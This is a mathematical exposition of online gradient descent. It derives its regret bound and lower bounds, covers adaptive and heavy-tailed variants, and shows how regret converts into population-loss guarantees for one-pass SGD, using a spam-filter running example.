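# From Online Gradient Descent Regret to Generalization Bounds for Networks Trained by SGD

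## Regret, population loss and stochastic gradient descent

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard way to train machine-learning models, including neural networks. At each step, it takes one example or a small batch and moves the model's parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the error on that data. A generalization bound is a theorem that gives an upper limit on a trained model's error on new data.

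One way to prove such a bound for SGD starts from online learning, which studies prediction on sequences without assuming they are random. Its basic quantity is regret, the learner's total loss over many rounds minus the total loss of one fixed choice on the same rounds. Online gradient descent, which has the same update as SGD, has small regret on every sequence of well-behaved losses. When the sequence consists of independent random examples, small regret implies small error on new data.

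### A learning problem

*Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (Hazan, 2019) uses spam filtering as a standard case. Each email becomes a vector $x$ with one coordinate per dictionary word, equal to 1 if the word occurs in the email and 0 if not. The label $y$ is $+1$ for a valid email and $-1$ for spam, and the pair $z=(x,y)$ is one example. The filter's parameters form a vector $w$ with one weight per word. The filter classifies an email by the sign of the score $\langle w,x\rangle$, the sum of the weights of the words in the email.

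A loss function puts a number on how badly $w$ does on $z$. The logistic loss is

$$f(w;z)=\ln\left(1+e^{-y\langle w,x\rangle}\right).$$

Suppose the dictionary has three words, the weights are $w=(-2,\,0.5,\,1)$, and an email contains the first two words. Its score is $-1.5$, so the filter classifies it as spam. The loss is about 0.20 if the email is spam and about 1.70 if it is valid. A filter with all weights zero has loss $\ln 2\approx 0.69$ on every email.

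Emails arrive from some distribution that nobody knows. The population loss is the expected loss on a new example from it, and the training loss is the average over the $n$ examples in hand:

$$F(w)=\mathbb{E}_z\,f(w;z),\qquad \widehat F(w)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n f(w;z_i).$$

The aim is a small $F(w)$. Only $\widehat F(w)$ is something one can compute.

### Convex and Lipschitz losses

A loss is convex in $w$ if, for all $w$, $v$ and every $\lambda$ between 0 and 1,

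$$f(\lambda w+(1-\lambda)v;z)\le\lambda f(w;z)+(1-\lambda)f(v;z).$$

On the straight line between two parameter vectors, in other words, the loss never rises above the chord that joins its two end values. For a differentiable loss there is an equivalent condition, and it does most of the work in what follows:

$$f(w;z)-f(u;z)\le\langle\nabla f(w;z),\,w-u\rangle\quad\text{for every }u.$$

The left side is how much lower the loss is at $u$ than at $w$. The right side depends only on the gradient at $w$ and the displacement between the two points. The gradient at $w$ therefore limits how much better any other point can be, however far away it is. This can fail for a non-convex loss, which may rise away from $w$ and then fall far below its value there, without the gradient at $w$ reflecting that drop.

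The logistic loss is convex because $\ln(1+e^{-s})$ is a convex function of the single number $s=y\langle w,x\rangle$, and $s$ is linear in $w$.

Some useful losses have kinks where no gradient exists. The hinge loss $\max(1-y\langle w,x\rangle,0)$ is one. At a kink a subgradient takes the gradient's place: any vector $g$ with

$$f(u;z)\ge f(w;z)+\langle g,\,u-w\rangle\quad\text{for every }u.$$

The vector $g$ is the slope of a plane that touches the graph at $w$ and never goes above it. For the absolute value $|s|$ at $s=0$, every slope from $-1$ to $1$ qualifies. Orabona (2019) notes in *Online Learning* that the regret proofs use no property of gradients except this inequality, so they apply unchanged to subgradients.

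The other assumption limits steepness. A loss is $G$-Lipschitz if

$$|f(w;z)-f(v;z)|\le G\,\|w-v\|\quad\text{for all }w,v,$$

so that moving the parameters a distance $r$ changes the loss by at most $Gr$. For a convex loss on the whole space this is the same as requiring every subgradient to have length at most $G$. The gradient of the logistic loss is

$$\nabla f(w;z)=-\frac{y\,x}{1+e^{\,y\langle w,x\rangle}},$$

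which is always shorter than $x$ itself. An email with $k$ distinct dictionary words has $\|x\|=\sqrt k$, so if no email has more than 400 of them, $G=20$ will do. The squared loss $(\langle w,x\rangle-y)^2$ behaves differently: its gradient grows without limit as $w$ moves away, and the loss is Lipschitz only if $w$ stays in a bounded region.

### The online game

Lecture notes by Kakade, in *Online Convex Programming and Gradient Descent*, describe the game in its usual form. In each round $t=1,\dots,T$:

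1. The learner chooses parameters $w_t$ from a convex set $W$, which may be the whole space.
2. Nature chooses a convex loss $f_t$.
3. The learner pays $f_t(w_t)$ and gets to see the whole function $f_t$.

The learner chooses $w_t$ knowing only the earlier losses. Kakade makes no statistical assumption about the sequence of losses, and Hazan allows each loss to depend on the $w_t$ the learner has just chosen. For the spam filter, $f_t(w)=f(w;z_t)$, where $z_t$ is the $t$-th email, and a spammer may write that email after studying the current filter.

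Against such an opponent no learner can promise a small total loss, since every round may be hard for everybody. What a learner can promise is to do nearly as well as a fixed alternative facing the same rounds. The regret against a comparator $u$, a single parameter vector held fixed throughout, is

$$\mathrm{Regret}_T(u)=\sum_{t=1}^T f_t(w_t)-\sum_{t=1}^T f_t(u).$$

If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the learner's average loss per round approaches that of $u$, or falls below it.

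Hazan compares the learner with the best fixed decision in hindsight. Orabona compares it with an arbitrary fixed $u$, which is more useful in practice when no best decision exists. Suppose some filter classifies every email correctly. Doubling all its weights lowers the logistic loss on every email, and repeated doubling brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero, so no finite $w$ minimises it. A guarantee relative to the minimiser would not apply here, but a guarantee relative to any chosen $u$ still does, with a bound that grows with the distance to $u$.

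A natural strategy for the learner is to play whatever would have done best on the rounds so far. For guessing numbers in $[0,1]$ under squared loss, this means playing the average of the past numbers, and Orabona proves that the regret is at most $4+4\ln T$ on every sequence. But the strategy can also fail completely. In another of Orabona's examples, the learner picks $w_t$ in $[-1,1]$ and the losses are $-0.5w$, then $w$, $-w$, $w$, $-w$ and so on. From the second round on, the best choice for the past rounds is always the endpoint where the next loss is 1, so the learner's loss is 1 in each of these rounds. The comparator $u=0$ has zero total loss, so the regret is at least $T-\tfrac32$.

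Online gradient descent avoids this by moving only a little after each round:

$$w_{t+1}=\Pi_W\left(w_t-\eta\,g_t\right),$$

where $g_t$ is a gradient or subgradient of $f_t$ at $w_t$, $\eta>0$ is the step size, and $\Pi_W$ replaces a point outside $W$ by the closest point inside it. If $W$ is the whole space, the projection does nothing. On the alternating sequence, with $w_1=0$, the parameter flips between $\eta/2$ and $-\eta/2$ and the learner pays $\eta/2$ a round. With $\eta=0.01$ and $T=10{,}000$ that comes to about 50 in total, against nearly 10,000 for the learner who chases the past optimum. A smaller $\eta$ would cost even less here, but it would also make the learner slow to reach a comparator far from the start, and the general regret bound comes from balancing those two costs.

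### The same update on random examples

SGD is this update with $f_t(w)=f(w;z_t)$, where $z_t$ is a random example. For the logistic loss, each step adds a multiple of $yx$ to $w$, and the multiple is largest when the filter's prediction is confidently wrong. Suppose $w=0$, $\eta=0.1$, and the next example is a spam email containing the first two dictionary words. The gradient is $(0.5,\,0.5,\,0)$, the new weights are $(-0.05,\,-0.05,\,0)$, and the loss on that email falls from 0.693 to 0.644.

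SGD can use one random example in place of the whole distribution because, for a fixed $w$, the expected value of $\nabla f(w;z)$ is $\nabla F(w)$. Each step is therefore a noisy gradient descent step on the population loss, even though nobody can evaluate that loss. This holds only if $z_t$ is fresh, meaning independent of the $w_t$ at which SGD takes the gradient.

One-pass SGD uses each of the $n$ training examples exactly once, so $T=n$ and each example is fresh when it is used, since $w_t$ depends only on $z_1,\dots,z_{t-1}$. If SGD instead draws repeatedly from a stored training set, the stochastic gradient is unbiased for the gradient of $\widehat F$ but not for that of $F$. Orabona warns against confusing the two procedures, because the guarantee covers $F$ in the first case and $\widehat F$ in the second.

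### Excess population loss and the generalization gap

Let $\widehat w$ be the parameters that a training run returns. Two quantities both go by the name of generalization, and they can come apart:

$$\underbrace{F(\widehat w)-F(u)}_{\text{excess population loss}}\qquad\qquad\underbrace{F(\widehat w)-\widehat F(\widehat w)}_{\text{generalization gap}}.$$

The excess population loss compares the output's loss on new data with a competitor's, while the generalization gap compares it with the output's own loss on the training set. The untrained filter $w=0$ has loss $\ln 2$ on every email, so its generalization gap is zero, but it is useless and its excess population loss against a good filter is large.

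Most of learning theory bounds the population loss by adding the training loss and the gap. The regret argument bounds the excess population loss directly, without using the training loss $\widehat F$, and this bound does not guarantee a small gap. Koren, Livni and colleagues (2023) proved this in *Benign Underfitting of Stochastic Gradient Descent* by constructing a convex 4-Lipschitz problem on the unit ball. On this problem, one-pass SGD with step size of order $1/\sqrt n$ has excess population loss of order $1/\sqrt n$, but its training loss exceeds both the minimum training loss and the population loss by constants that do not shrink with $n$.

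In this construction an example $z$ is a very long string of bits, each equal to 1 with small probability. One term of the loss is the length of $w$ after zeroing every coordinate where $z$ has a 0. A new example has 1s on almost none of the coordinates where $w$ is nonzero, so the population loss is close to zero throughout the ball. Another term makes step $t$ of SGD change a coordinate where all the earlier examples $z_1,\dots,z_{t-1}$ have a 1. After $n$ steps $w$ has entries of size $\eta$ on $n$ such coordinates, and the training example $z_i$ has 1s on the roughly $n-i$ of them that SGD changed after processing it. The loss on $z_i$ is therefore at least about $\eta\sqrt{n-i}$. With $\eta=1/\sqrt n$, this bound is 0.7 or more for every example in the first half of the training set.

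This example is artificial, since it needs a number of coordinates exponential in $n$ and a loss with sharp kinks. For smooth convex losses, such as the logistic loss, Koren and colleagues cite an earlier result by Hardt and others that bounds the gap after one pass by order $1/\sqrt n$. The example still shows that a proof bounding the excess population loss for all convex Lipschitz losses cannot also prove that the gap is small.

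Online gradient descent has a regret bound that holds for every sequence of convex Lipschitz losses. If the losses come from independent examples and the run uses each example once, the expected population loss, averaged over the parameter vectors $w_1,\dots,w_T$, exceeds the comparator's population loss $F(u)$ by at most the regret bound divided by $T$. A neural network's loss is not convex in its weights, but for a very wide network it satisfies the convexity inequality up to a small error in a region around the starting weights. If the SGD iterates and the comparator all lie in that region, the same proof holds with the error added to the bound.

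### Where the ideas came from

The update itself goes back to Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*. They wanted the point at which an unknown increasing function $M$ takes a given value $\alpha$, when each experiment at a level $w$ returns only a noisy observation with mean $M(w)$. Their rule, in one dimension, was

$$w_{t+1}=w_t+\eta_t(\alpha-Y_t),$$

with $Y_t$ the observation at $w_t$ and step sizes $\eta_t$ shrinking like $1/t$. One use they had in mind was finding the dose at which a given fraction of subjects respond, when the experimenter learns only whether each subject did. If $M$ is the derivative of a convex population loss and $\alpha=0$, the rule is SGD with a single parameter. They proved that the expected squared distance to the solution goes to zero, for bounded observations, but gave no rate.

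The concept of regret originated separately, in decision theory. Orabona traces the idea to Leonard Savage in 1951 and the word to John Milnor in the same year. Savage disliked the word because he found it too emotional. James Hannan extended the idea to repeated games in 1957.

Guarantees for arbitrary sequences entered machine learning through the perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's linear classifier, which updates its weights only after a mistake, by adding $yx$. If every $x$ has length at most $R$ and some unit vector $u$ satisfies $y\langle u,x\rangle\ge\gamma>0$ on every example, the perceptron makes at most $R^2/\gamma^2$ mistakes, for any sequence length and order. This bound is relative to a comparator, $u$, and involves no probability. Littlestone (1989), in *From On-Line to Batch Learning*, turned such mistake bounds into guarantees for random data by running the online algorithm, testing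 every hypothesis it produces on further examples and returning the best. David Helmbold and Manfred Warmuth later showed that the extra test set is unnecessary if a hypothesis is picked from the run at random and a bound in expectation is enough.

Cesa-Bianchi, Conconi and Gentile, in *On the Generalization Ability of On-line Learning Algorithms*, replaced bounds in expectation with bounds that hold with high probability, for any online algorithm and any bounded loss. If the loss is convex, their bound applies to the average of the hypotheses. In the journal version (2004), they stress that the main tools come from a model with no probabilistic assumptions about the data.

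Zinkevich (2003), in *Online Convex Programming and Generalized Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent*, introduced a gradient algorithm for the game with general convex losses, though Orabona credits Geoffrey Gordon with setting up the framework in 1999. *Logarithmic Regret Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization* (Kalai, Agarwal and colleagues, 2006) summarises Zinkevich's result as a regret bound that grows like $\sqrt T$ for any sequence of convex costs. Dividing this bound by $T$ gives the $1/\sqrt T$ rate of one-pass SGD.

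## The regret bound of online gradient descent

A large step makes online gradient descent overreact to each loss, and a small one makes it slow to reach a distant comparator. The regret bound puts a number on both costs. Let $W$ be a closed convex set, possibly the whole space, let every loss $f_t$ be convex and $G$-Lipschitz, and let $D=\|w_1-u\|$ be the distance from the start to a comparator $u$ in $W$. Then with a fixed step size $\eta$,

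$$\mathrm{Regret}_T(u)\le\frac{D^2}{2\eta}+\frac{\eta G^2T}{2}.$$

Kakade proves this in a few lines by tracking the squared distance between the iterate and $u$. His theorem assumes a bounded set and takes $D$ to be its diameter, but the proof needs only the distance from the starting point to $u$.

### The proof

Write $d_t=\|w_t-u\|$. Before any projection, the update moves $w_t$ to $w_t-\eta g_t$. Expanding the square gives

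$$\|w_t-\eta g_t-u\|^2=d_t^2-2\eta\langle g_t,w_t-u\rangle+\eta^2\|g_t\|^2.$$

Projecting onto $W$ cannot increase this distance. Suppose $v$ lies outside $W$ and $p$ is the point of $W$ closest to it. The angle at $p$ between the directions to $v$ and to $u$ is at least 90 degrees. If it were smaller, a short move from $p$ towards $u$ would come closer to $v$. The move would also stay inside $W$, because $W$ is convex and contains $u$, which contradicts the choice of $p$. In the triangle $v,p,u$ the side opposite that angle is the longest, so $\|p-u\|\le\|v-u\|$. More generally, projections onto convex sets are non-expansive, meaning they never increase the distance between two points.

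So $d_{t+1}^2$ is at most the right-hand side of the expansion, and rearranging gives

$$\langle g_t,w_t-u\rangle\le\frac{d_t^2-d_{t+1}^2}{2\eta}+\frac{\eta}{2}\|g_t\|^2.$$

By convexity, $f_t(w_t)-f_t(u)\le\langle g_t,w_t-u\rangle$, so the left side is an upper bound on the difference in losses. The proof uses convexity only here, and only for the pair $w_t,u$. If the inequality held only up to an error $\varepsilon$, as for a very wide network, each round would add at most $\varepsilon$ to the bound.

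Summing over the $T$ rounds, each $d_t^2$ between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and they cancel:

$$\mathrm{Regret}_T(u)\le\frac{D^2-d_{T+1}^2}{2\eta}+\frac{\eta}{2}\sum_{t=1}^T\|g_t\|^2.$$

Dropping $-d_{T+1}^2$ can only increase the right side. The Lipschitz condition gives $\|g_t\|\le G$, so the sum of the $\|g_t\|^2$ is at most $G^2T$, which proves the theorem.

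The bound involves no probability. It holds on every sequence, including one where an opponent picks $f_t$ after seeing $w_t$. The bound does not depend explicitly on the number of parameters, though that number can affect $G$. In the spam filter, $G$ grew with the square root of the number of distinct words in an email.

### What the two terms measure

The term $D^2/(2\eta)$ accounts for the distance the learner has to travel from $w_1$ to $u$. Suppose the loss is $|w-10|$ in every round, with $w_1=0$, $u=10$ and $\eta=0.1$. The learner moves 0.1 a round, reaches 10 after 100 rounds and stays there. Its total loss on the way is $10+9.9+\dots+0.1=505$. Of this, $D^2/(2\eta)$ accounts for 500, and the other 5 comes from the 100 gradients of length 1, each of which adds $\eta/2=0.05$.

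The term $\eta G^2T/2$ bounds the regret from reacting to losses only after they have happened. With the alternating losses of the previous section, the learner starts at the comparator $u=0$, so the distance term in the bound is zero and only $\eta G^2T/2$ remains. For $\eta=0.01$ and $T=10{,}000$, the learner's regret of about 50 almost equals this term.

So neither term is an artefact of the proof. For linear losses on the whole space, every inequality up to and including the summed one is an equality, so the summed formula gives the regret exactly.

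### Choosing the step size

The travel term falls as $\eta$ grows and the reaction term rises. Setting the derivative $-D^2/(2\eta^2)+G^2T/2$ to zero gives

$$\eta=\frac{D}{G\sqrt T},\qquad \mathrm{Regret}_T(u)\le DG\sqrt T,$$

with each term contributing half. For $D=10$, $G=1$ and $T=10{,}000$, the step is $\eta=0.1$, each term is 500, and the regret is at most 1,000, or 0.1 per round. A learner who never moved could have a regret of $DG=10$ per round. To get from 0.1 down to 0.05 takes four times as many rounds and half the step.

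If the step is $c$ times the best one, the travel term shrinks by a factor $c$ and the reaction term grows by the same factor, so the bound becomes

$$\frac12\left(c+\frac1c\right)DG\sqrt T.$$

| Step size $\eta$ | $c$ | $D^2/(2\eta)$ | $\eta G^2T/2$ | Regret bound | Per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1/10 | 5,000 | 50 | 5,050 | 0.505 |
| 0.05 | 1/2 | 1,000 | 250 | 1,250 | 0.125 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
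| 0.2 | 2 | 250 | 1,000 | 1,250 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 10 | 50 | 5,000 | 5,050 | 0.505 |

A step size that is off by a factor of two raises the regret bound by 25 percent. A factor of ten multiplies the bound by about five, and a larger factor $c$ multiplies it by roughly $c/2$. A wrong guess about the problem has the same effect. For example, a learner who believes the distance is $\widehat D$ and sets $\eta=\widehat D/(G\sqrt T)$ is off by a factor of $c=\widehat D/D$.

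The bound's usefulness depends a lot on $G$. For the spam filter with at most 400 distinct words per email, $G=20$. A comparator at distance 10 then gives a regret bound of 2 per email after 10,000 emails, while the filter with all weights zero has a loss of only 0.69 on each. Against a comparator with zero loss, the guaranteed average loss drops below 0.69 only after about 83,000 emails. The bound is loose partly because the last line of the proof replaces $\|g_t\|$ by $G$. The logistic loss has small gradients on emails that the filter classifies confidently and correctly, and keeping the actual norms leads to regret bounds that shrink with the comparator's loss.

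### Decreasing steps

The tuned step requires $T$ in advance. On a set $W$ of bounded diameter $B$, the learner can instead use $\eta_t=B/(G\sqrt t)$, and Hazan proves

$$\mathrm{Regret}_T(u)\le\tfrac32\,BG\sqrt T\quad\text{for every }T.$$

The one-step inequality holds as before with $\eta_t$ in place of $\eta$, but the distances no longer cancel, because each has a different denominator on its two appearances. Collecting the coefficient of each $d_t^2$ gives

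$$\sum_{t=1}^T\frac{d_t^2-d_{t+1}^2}{2\eta_t}\le\frac{d_1^2}{2\eta_1}+\sum_{t=2}^T\left(\frac1{2\eta_t}-\frac1{2\eta_{t-1}}\right)d_t^2.$$

The brackets are non-negative because the step sizes decrease, so replacing each $d_t$ with its upper bound $B$ cannot decrease the sum, which then telescopes to $B^2/(2\eta_T)=BG\sqrt T/2$. The reaction terms add up to $\frac{BG}{2}\sum_{t\le T} 1/\sqrt t$, which is at most $BG\sqrt T$ because $\sum_{t\le T}1/\sqrt t\le2\sqrt T$. The total is therefore at most $\frac32BG\sqrt T$.

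If the domain is a ball of radius 10 and the algorithm starts at its centre, the diameter is 20 and the bound for $G=1$ and $T=10{,}000$ is 3,000. The fixed step gives a bound of 1,000 because no comparator is further than 10 from the centre.

The proof now depends on the learner's distance from $u$ in every round, while the fixed-step proof used only the starting distance. In an unbounded space nothing limits those distances, and Orabona and Pál (2016), in *Scale-Free Online Learning*, showed that the algorithm itself can fail. In their example, the learner moves on the real line with $w_1=0$ and $\eta_t=1/\sqrt t$. The gradient is $-1$ in the first half of the rounds and $+1$ in the second. The learner climbs to about $1.41\sqrt T$ in the first half. Its steps are smaller in the second half, so it moves back only about $0.59\sqrt T$ and incurs a large loss in each of those rounds because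 it is still far above zero. The regret against $u=0$ is at least $T^{3/2}/20$ for every $T\ge42$, so the average regret per round grows without limit.

At $T=10{,}000$ the regret is about 81,000. The gradients sum to zero, so every fixed comparator, including the learner's starting point, has total loss zero, and the learner has the same regret against all of them. With a fixed step of 0.1 on the same sequence, the learner returns exactly to 0 and has a regret of 500. The counterexample also applies to common versions of AdaGrad, which sets its steps from the lengths of past gradients. Because the gradients here have length 1, those versions use the same steps $1/\sqrt t$.

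One way out is to rescale the whole history whenever the step changes:

$$w_{t+1}=w_1-\eta_t\sum_{s=1}^t g_s.$$

An early gradient then counts as much as a late one. On the sequence above, this learner ends where it began and finishes about 81,000 ahead of the fixed comparators. Orabona and Pál prove a regret bound for a version of this rule on unbounded sets, but the bound grows with $\|u\|^2$ rather than $\|u\|$. *Isotuning With Applications To Scale-Free Online Learning* (2021) gives a related fix that mixes each new iterate with the starting point. If the learner knows $D$ and only $T$ is unknown, it can also run in blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, … rounds, restarting each block from $w_1$ with a fixed step tuned to that block. The regret bounds for the blocks add up to at most about $3.4\,DG\sqrt T$.

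### No learner can do better in the worst case

Abernethy, Bartlett and colleagues (2008), in *Optimal Strategies and Minimax Lower Bounds for Online Convex Games*, found for one setting the exact regret when both sides play optimally. The learner chooses points from a ball of radius $r$ in at least three dimensions, the adversary chooses linear losses $f_t(w)=\langle g_t,w\rangle$ with $\|g_t\|\le G$, and both know $T$. The regret is then $rG\sqrt T$, which equals the upper bound that online gradient descent guarantees when it starts at the centre of the ball.

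Let $S_{t-1}=g_1+\dots+g_{t-1}$ be the sum of the past gradients. After seeing $w_t$, the adversary picks a vector $g_t$ of length $G$ perpendicular to both $w_t$ and $S_{t-1}$. Such a vector always exists in three or more dimensions. Since $\langle g_t,w_t\rangle=0$, the learner's total loss is zero whatever it does. Since each new gradient is perpendicular to the sum so far, Pythagoras gives $\|S_t\|^2=\|S_{t-1}\|^2+G^2$, so $\|S_T\|=G\sqrt T$. The comparator at distance $r$ from the centre in the direction $-S_T$ has total loss $-rG\sqrt T$, so the learner's regret is $rG\sqrt T$. With $r=10$, $G=1$ and $T=10{,}000$, every learner has a regret of 1,000, the same number as in the worked example.

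Unlike a random sample of emails, that adversary reacts to the learner. But Hazan notes that the order $DG\sqrt T$ is unavoidable even when the losses come independently from one fixed distribution. Suppose the learner picks $w_t$ in $[-1,1]$ and a fair coin then decides whether the loss is $w$ or $-w$. The learner's expected loss is zero in every round. After 10,000 flips the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 80, so the better endpoint has a total loss of about $-80$, and the expected regret against it is about 80. Online gradient descent started at the centre guarantees a regret of at most 100.

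The better endpoint here depends on how the coins fall, and the expected regret against a comparator fixed before the flips is zero. Fair coins therefore give a lower bound on regret but not on population loss. The standard argument for population loss uses a slightly biased coin.

The lower bound uses linear losses, which have no curvature. A loss is $\alpha$-strongly convex if it lies above each of its tangent planes by at least $\frac\alpha2$ times the squared distance from the point of contact. Hazan proves a regret of at most $\frac{G^2}{2\alpha}(1+\ln T)$ for such losses with steps $\eta_t=1/(\alpha t)$. These steps give each $d_t^2$ in the earlier sum a coefficient of $\alpha/2$, which the curvature cancels. The logistic loss is not strongly convex because it flattens out as predictions become more confident.

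### The cost of not knowing the distance

In practice, the distance to a good comparator is unknown. *Parameter-free Mirror Descent* (2022) gives the best regret of gradient descent from the origin as $\|u\|\sqrt{\sum_t\|g_t\|^2}$, which requires the step $\|u\|/\sqrt{\sum_t\|g_t\|^2}$. This step depends on both the comparator's norm and the future gradients. Without knowing them, one can use $\eta=1/(G\sqrt T)$, which gives the bound $\frac12(D^2+1)G\sqrt T$, quadratic in the distance $D$.

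Parameter-free methods get close to linear dependence without the right step. One well-known construction treats the learner as a gambler. Take one dimension with $|g_t|\le1$ and linear losses. The gambler starts with a small sum $\varepsilon$, stakes $w_t$ in round $t$, and wins $-g_tw_t$. Its wealth after $T$ rounds is $\varepsilon$ minus its total loss, so with $S_t=-(g_1+\dots+g_t)$,

$$\mathrm{Regret}_T(u)=\varepsilon-\mathrm{Wealth}_T+uS_T.$$

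A gambler who bets the fraction $S_{t-1}/t$ of its wealth in round $t$ ends with wealth of order at least $\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt T}e^{S_T^2/(2T)}$. For any fixed $u$, this exponential grows faster than $uS_T$ as $S_T$ increases, so the regret is at most $\varepsilon$ plus a term of order $|u|\sqrt{T\ln(1+|u|T/\varepsilon)}$.

This rule has no step size. When the gradients keep pointing the same way, the stake nearly doubles each round. From $\varepsilon=10^{-8}$, it passes 10 in round 35. Gradient descent with a fixed step tuned for a distance of $10^{-8}$ over 10,000 rounds would move at most $10^{-6}$ in that time.

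Carmon and Hinder (2024), in *The Price of Adaptivity in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, asked how much of the remaining penalty is unavoidable. Their setting is already stochastic, with independent random examples and error measured by the population loss. When the learner knows both $D$ and $G$, the best achievable expected excess population loss is of order $DG/\sqrt T$. Suppose instead that the learner knows only that $D$ lies between 1 and $\rho$ and $G$ between 1 and $\ell$. The price of adaptivity is the largest factor, over values in those ranges, by which its worst-case error exceeds what a learner with the true values could achieve. A price of 1 would mean that knowing the true values gives no advantage. The price never needs to exceed the order of $\sqrt T$, because a learner that stays at its starting point already achieves that.

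If the learner knows $G$, not knowing the distance worsens the guarantee in expectation by a factor of order $\sqrt{\ln\rho}$. A 2014 method by Brendan McMahan and Francesco Orabona achieves this, and Carmon and Hinder proved that no method can improve the order. The method uses a deliberately tiny guess at the distance. Even a guess of $10^{-8}$ for a true distance of 10 worsens the guarantee only by a factor of order $\sqrt{\ln 10^9}\approx4.6$.

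The proof that some such factor must remain uses the biased coin. Each example has loss $|w|$ or $|w-\rho|$, and a small bias $b$ makes one of them slightly more common. The minimiser is the point favoured by the bias, 0 or $\rho$, and ending at the wrong one adds about $b\rho$ to the expected loss. If the minimiser is $\rho$, even an informed learner would have an error of order $\rho/\sqrt T$, so the mistake is a modest multiple of that. If the minimiser is 0, the benchmark is only of order $1/\sqrt T$, so the same mistake is $\rho$ times worse relative to it. A cautious learner must therefore stay near 0 until the evidence for $\rho$ is overwhelming, which requires $b^2T$ to be of order $\ln\rho$. When the minimiser is $\rho$ and $b$ is of order $\sqrt{\ln\rho/T}$, the learner can still wrongly stay near 0, and its error then exceeds the benchmark by a factor of order $b\sqrt T$, or $\sqrt{\ln\rho}$.

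The extra factor in the error from not knowing the distance in advance can be smaller if the learner bounds the median error instead of the expected error. For an earlier method of Carmon and Hinder, this factor grows only with $\ln\ln\rho$ (and $\ln\ln T$), and their lower bound is of order $\sqrt{\ln\ln\rho}$ for methods that use one gradient per example. The lower bound comes from a noisy binary search over about $\ln\rho$ candidate distances $1,e,e^2,\dots$, where each gradient gives slightly biased evidence about whether to go further out or come back. A high-probability bound can be smaller than one in expectation because the method takes the tolerated failure probability as an input, and a rare trip out to distance $\rho$ can dominate the mean without affecting the median.

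Carmon and Hinder prove that when the learner knows neither $D$ nor $G$, its worst-case error grows by a factor of at least order $\min(\ell,\rho)/\sqrt T$, up to a maximum of $\sqrt T$. Their proof compares two problems. In the first, every example has the loss $a|w-\rho|$ for a small constant $a$. In the second, roughly one example in $T$ instead has a loss centred at 0 that is steep enough to move the population minimiser to 0. With constant probability the learner never meets that example, so it sees identical data in both problems and must fail on one of them. With 10,000 examples, this bound gives no increase in error when $D$ and $G$ are each uncertain by a factor of 100. When each is uncertain by a factor of 10,000, the learner does no better in the worst case, up to a constant, than if it had stayed at the start. Knowing $D$ alone avoids this problem, because steps based on the observed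 gradient lengths then adapt fully to $G$.

### Gradients without a bound

The results so far assume $\|g_t\|\le G$, but the fixed-step proof uses this only in its last line, to bound the sum of $\|g_t\|^2$. If the learner instead receives a noisy gradient with the right conditional mean and $\mathbb E\|g_t\|^2\le G^2$, taking expectations gives the same bound on expected regret. Finite variance is therefore enough for a tuned step. When $D$ and $G$ are unknown, this weaker condition raises Carmon and Hinder's lower bound to order $\min(\ell,\rho)$, without the earlier division by $\sqrt T$ and again up to a ceiling of $\sqrt T$.

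Some measurements of the noise in stochastic gradients suggest that its variance may be infinite. The usual model of such heavy tails assumes only that $\mathbb E\|\xi_t\|^p\le\sigma^p$ for some $p$ between 1 and 2, where $\xi_t$ is the difference between the observed gradient and the true one. If the variance is infinite, so is the reaction term $\frac\eta2\mathbb E\|g_t\|^2$, and the standard proof gives no bound. On an unbounded domain, SGD can diverge.

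On a set of bounded diameter $B$, though, Liu (2025), in *Online Convex Optimization with Heavy Tails*, proved that unmodified online gradient descent still has an expected regret of order

$$GB\sqrt T+\sigma B\,T^{1/p}$$

with steps equal to the smaller of $B/(G\sqrt t)$ and $B/(\sigma t^{1/p})$. The proof starts from a sharper one-step inequality, which keeps a negative term that the usual argument gives away:

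$$\langle g_t,w_t-u\rangle\le\frac{d_t^2-d_{t+1}^2}{2\eta_t}+\langle g_t,w_t-w_{t+1}\rangle-\frac{\|w_t-w_{t+1}\|^2}{2\eta_t}.$$

Consider the part of the middle term that comes from noise of length $s=\|\xi_t\|$. If the move has length $x$, this part is at most $sx$, and the negative term limits the net effect to the order of $\eta_ts^2$, as in the standard proof. But $x$ is also at most $B$, because both points lie in the set, so the effect never exceeds $sB$ either. A quantity below both limits is below any weighted geometric mean of them, and the right weights give

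$$(\eta_ts^2)^{p-1}(sB)^{2-p}=\eta_t^{p-1}s^pB^{2-p}.$$

The noise now appears only through its $p$-th power, which has finite expectation. Summing over the rounds with $\eta_t$ of order $B/(\sigma t^{1/p})$ gives the term $\sigma BT^{1/p}$.

For $p=2$ this is the usual $\sqrt T$. For $p=1.5$ the noise part of the average regret falls like $T^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times as many rounds, compared with four times as many for $p=2$. The rate is the best possible, and Liu shows that a version of AdaGrad achieves it without needing $G$, $\sigma$ or $p$, though it still needs $B$. These bounds hold only for the expected regret. On unbounded sets, an earlier method by Jiujia Zhang and Ashok Cutkosky achieves regret of order $(G+\sigma)\|u\|T^{1/p}$ with high probability, up to logarithmic factors. It clips long gradients, adds a regularising penalty to the losses, and needs $G$, $\sigma$,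 $p$ and $T$ in advance.

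## From regret to expected population loss

The regret bound limits the loss of online gradient descent on the examples it processes. It also bounds the population loss, because one-pass SGD computes the loss on each example before updating on it, so every term $f(w_t;z_t)$ in the regret is the loss of $w_t$ on new data.

### The conversion step by step

Let $z_1,\dots,z_n$ be independent draws from one distribution. Fix the starting point $w_1$ and the comparator $u$ before drawing the sample, then run online gradient descent through it once with step size $\eta$, so that $T=n$ and $f_t(w)=f(w;z_t)$.

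The vector $w_t$ depends only on $z_1,\dots,z_{t-1}$. Given those examples, $w_t$ is a fixed vector and $z_t$ is still a fresh draw, so the expected loss on $z_t$ is by definition the population loss:

$$\mathbb E\left[f(w_t;z_t)\mid z_1,\dots,z_{t-1}\right]=F(w_t).$$

Averaging over the earlier examples gives $\mathbb E f(w_t;z_t)=\mathbb E F(w_t)$. The comparator does not depend on any example, so $\mathbb E f(u;z_t)=F(u)$. Subtracting and summing over the rounds gives

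$$\sum_{t=1}^n\mathbb E\left[F(w_t)-F(u)\right]=\mathbb E\left[\mathrm{Regret}_n(u)\right]\le\frac{D^2}{2\eta}+\frac{\eta G^2n}{2}.$$

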